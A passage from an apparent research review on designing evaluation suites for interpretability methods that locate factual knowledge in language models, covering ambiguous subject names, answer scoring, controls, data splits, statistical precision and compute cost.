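Subject names can also mislead by evoking a different and often better-known entity, a problem Rohweder and colleagues call reference competition. The dataset lists Rolf Thommessen as an actor, but the entity lens ranked "whistlebl" first for him, which they attribute to a law firm called Thommessen, known for digital whistleblowing. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top tokens included "Israel" and "Holocaust", apparently because of the rabbi Henry Sobel. The star "rho01 Cnc" evoked "machining", since CNC also stands for computerised numerical control.

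These examples are convincing, but Rohweder and colleagues don't report how many names have this problem. The lens also doesn't prove that the model mistakes the actor for the law firm, because the surname could evoke the firm at an intermediate layer while the model still answers questions about the actor correctly. Rohweder and colleagues recommend checking which entity each model associates with a name, since this may differ between models. An obvious check is to ask the model who the person is. Deleting every ambiguous name would leave mostly famous people, so it would be better to flag these names and report their scores separately.

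A third problem is that some subjects' names contain the answer. For this reason, KAMEL leaves out the question of which sport the Kenya national rugby league team plays, and BEAR leaves out the question of who makes the Apple Watch. Removing such questions is even more important when testing a mechanism, because a linear map could answer them correctly just by copying part of the subject. A few such questions would still be useful as a separate test of copying.

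### Scoring complete answers

BEAR scores complete answers by comparing whole sentences. To test whether a model knows Uganda's capital, Wiland and colleagues insert each possible answer into "The capital of Uganda is …" and add up the log-probabilities of the sentence's tokens:

log p(sentence) = log p(t₁) + log p(t₂ | t₁) + log p(t₃ | t₁, t₂) + …

In their example, the sentence with "Kampala" scores −6.2, "Bandar Seri Begawan" −7.1, "Thimphu" −8.4 and "Buenos Aires" −9.8, so the model gets the question right. Averaging the token scores instead of adding them worked less well. A long word can have an unlikely first token followed by almost certain ones, which raise the average.

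This method handles long answers, but the model only has to choose from a list. Kalo and Fichtel instead let the model write its own answers and compare them with all the names Wikidata gives for each correct object. In their example, Natalie Portman speaks five languages and the model lists four, of which three are right, so its precision is 3/4, its recall is 3/5, and its F1 score is 67%. This works for one-to-many relations, which BEAR does not test.

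These methods need some adaptation to test mechanisms, and what follows is inference. With a knowledge edit or a function vector, the model can write a complete answer while the intervention is in place. A linear map is harder to score because it predicts only one token. Letting the model continue from that token would give the map too much credit. If the map supplies "John", the model can still read the question and add the right surname itself.

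A suite could partly solve this by moving the answers' shared beginning into the prompt, as Rohweder and colleagues did with the space before a year. If the prompt ends with "attended the University of", the next token has to distinguish Michigan from Oxford. This would not work for mothers, because giving the first name changes the question. The suite could instead use people whose mothers' names all start with different tokens. A match would then identify one mother within that group, but it still wouldn't show that the map encodes her surname.

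Each relation also needs several phrasings, and BEAR has three. One BERT model's accuracy on capitals fell by about 80% when the prompt referred to a "governmental seat" instead of a capital, but the Llama 2 models' accuracy did not fall. Linear maps seem less sensitive to phrasing, because their scores changed little when Hernandez and colleagues tested four relations with two to four phrasings each. At least one phrasing should put the subject first, and at least one should put the relation first. This requirement is an inference from how these models work. A subject's vectors can contain information about the relation only if the relation comes earlier in the prompt.

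### Which controls are necessary?

The most basic control is a guessing baseline. Kalo and Fichtel cite a finding that always giving each relation's most common answer in a training set scores 17.3% on LAMA overall. BEAR balances its answers, which makes guessing less effective, and random guessing scores 4.7% on it. But balancing excludes relations in which one answer dominates, so a broad suite should keep some of these and report the guessing score next to the mechanism's. Fitting the same kind of map to shuffled objects would show how well the method can score without a real relation to find.

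A mechanism should also fail where its explanation predicts failure. For example, a map for capitals shouldn't return the instruments people play, and the cross-evaluation used by Christ and colleagues would show whether it does.

Researchers need separate facts for fitting a mechanism, choosing its settings and scoring it. KAMEL already divides each relation into 1,000 training, 200 validation and 200 test questions. Choosing settings and scoring them on the same facts can inflate the score. Suppose a map has 36 possible settings, as in the search over layers and β by Rohweder and colleagues, and each setting is right half the time. If the settings' errors were independent, the best of the 36 would score about 71% on average on 24 facts, by luck. Real settings make many of the same errors, so the inflation would be smaller, but scoring the chosen setting on fresh facts removes it.

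Researchers should hold out whole groups of relations, such as every relation with a country as its answer, because a random split, which Christ and colleagues used, leaves relations in the training set that are very similar to the test relations. A separate test is to hold out a type of subject, for example by fitting a map to the countries of landmarks and companies and then testing it on foods.

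The suite should include several model families, but they will know different facts. In tests by Hernandez and colleagues, GPT-J correctly named about 183 mothers with eight examples in the prompt, and LLaMA-13B named about 614 with five. A difference between the two models' scores could therefore come from the people in each sample. Reporting results both for all the facts each model knows and for only the facts that every model knows would separate differences between models from differences between samples.

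### How precise would the results be?

Three calculations show how much the existing samples can establish.

**One relation with 24 facts.** In OLMo-3-7B, the map for capitals had a faithfulness of 87.5%, or 21 of 24 countries. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error, where p is the score and n is the number of facts, is

1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

This gives a margin of 13 percentage points, so the interval would run from 74% to 101%, above the possible maximum of 100%. Wilson's method, which works better for small samples and high scores, gives 69% to 96%. For a score of 50%, the first method would give a margin of 20 points.

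Even this is optimistic, because Rohweder and colleagues scored every country, including eight that served as worked examples and eight that they used to fit the map. If only the other eight counted and seven were right, the interval would be 53% to 98%. Repeating the test with different examples, as Hernandez and colleagues did 24 times, shows how much the choice of examples matters, but it doesn't add any countries.

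**A correlation of 0.74 over 28 relations.** This is the correlation between the contrastive entity lens and faithfulness. To calculate an interval, we first transform the correlation r so that its error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)] = 0.95

The standard error of z is 1/√(28 − 3) = 0.2. The interval for z is therefore 0.95 ± 0.39, which converts to correlations from 0.51 to 0.87. The interval should be slightly wider for a rank correlation, and wider still if relations overlap. With 100 independent relations, it would run from 0.64 to 0.82.

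Comparing two predictors is also hard with so few relations. When Rohweder and colleagues repeatedly resampled the relations, the 95% interval for the difference between their two lenses included zero in all seven models.

**Averages over facts and over relations.** Relations in that study had between 19 and 994 facts. For the largest and one of the smallest, mother and gender, faithfulness was 7% and 53%. The two ways of averaging them are

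over facts: (994 × 7 + 19 × 53)/1,013 = 8%

over relations: (7 + 53)/2 = 30%

The difference is smaller across all 28 relations, where the average is 58.7% if each fact counts equally and 65.5% if each relation does (calculated from the published scores and the dataset's fact counts). Seven relations contain two-thirds of the facts and the 11 smallest contain less than 3%, so the average over facts mostly reflects those seven. To measure how many relations a mechanism handles, a suite should weight each relation equally, as KAMEL does. It should still publish every relation's score and interval.

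### Breadth, depth and cost

With a fixed number of facts, testing more relations makes the score for each one less precise. The next table shows three ways to divide 10,000 facts among relations. The margin of error for one relation assumes a score near 50%. The margin for the average across relations assumes that the relations are a random sample and that their scores have a standard deviation of 29 points, as in the 28 relations above.

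| Design | Margin for one relation | Margin for the average over relations |
|---|---|---|
| 25 relations with 400 facts each | ±5 points | ±11 points |
| 100 relations with 100 facts each | ±10 points | ±6 points |
| 400 relations with 25 facts each | ±20 points | ±3 points |

About 100 relations with 100 facts each seems a reasonable compromise for tests that run automatically, such as fitting linear maps and function vectors. A smaller group of perhaps 15 to 20 relations, made up of matched pairs with 400 facts each, could support more demanding experiments, such as switching off neurons and checking whether an edit changes connected facts. Some relations can't reach 400 facts, such as those with one fact per country, because there are fewer than 200 countries. These numbers follow from the margins in the table, and no source proposes them exactly. The margins assume random sampling, which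 is doubtful because nobody has a complete list of relations to sample from.

The amount of computing needed for the broad part looks manageable. Rohweder and colleagues used about 35 GPU-hours for 28 relations in seven models, or about 11 minutes per relation per model. If the time grows in proportion, 100 relations with three phrasings in seven models would take about 375 GPU-hours. They saved time by calculating each Jacobian's effect on a vector directly, which takes a few passes through the network, instead of building the whole matrix, which takes one pass per dimension. Counting names in OLMo's training text took another 1,200 CPU core-hours and 3.6 terabytes of disk space.

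Scoring can also take a lot of computing time. BEAR needs a separate sentence for every possible answer, roughly 600,000 across its three phrasings, and Wiland and colleagues made the smaller version because the larger one took too long. Gottesman and colleagues estimated that one of their datasets, with 65 million questions, would take 200 days on a GPU, so they used about 70,000. Checking names, answers and phrasings by hand may well take more effort than running the models.

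Not every claim needs the whole suite. This table lists the test that would establish each kind of generalisation.

| Claim | What stays fixed | What changes | Result that would establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works on new subjects | The fitted map, vector or set of components | The subjects, including some of an unfamiliar type | It clearly beats the most common answer on at least 100 unseen facts |
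| The method can be refitted | The fitting procedure and the rules for choosing settings | The relation | It succeeds on unseen facts for most of about 100 varied relations, with every failure reported |
| It transfers to another relation | The fitted map, vector or set of components | The relation, after removing all similar ones from the fitting data | It works on the held-out group and fails on unrelated controls |
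| It recurs in other models | The procedure, questions and scoring | The model's family, size and training data | Interventions find components with the same function, or maps succeed on the same relations, in several separately trained families |
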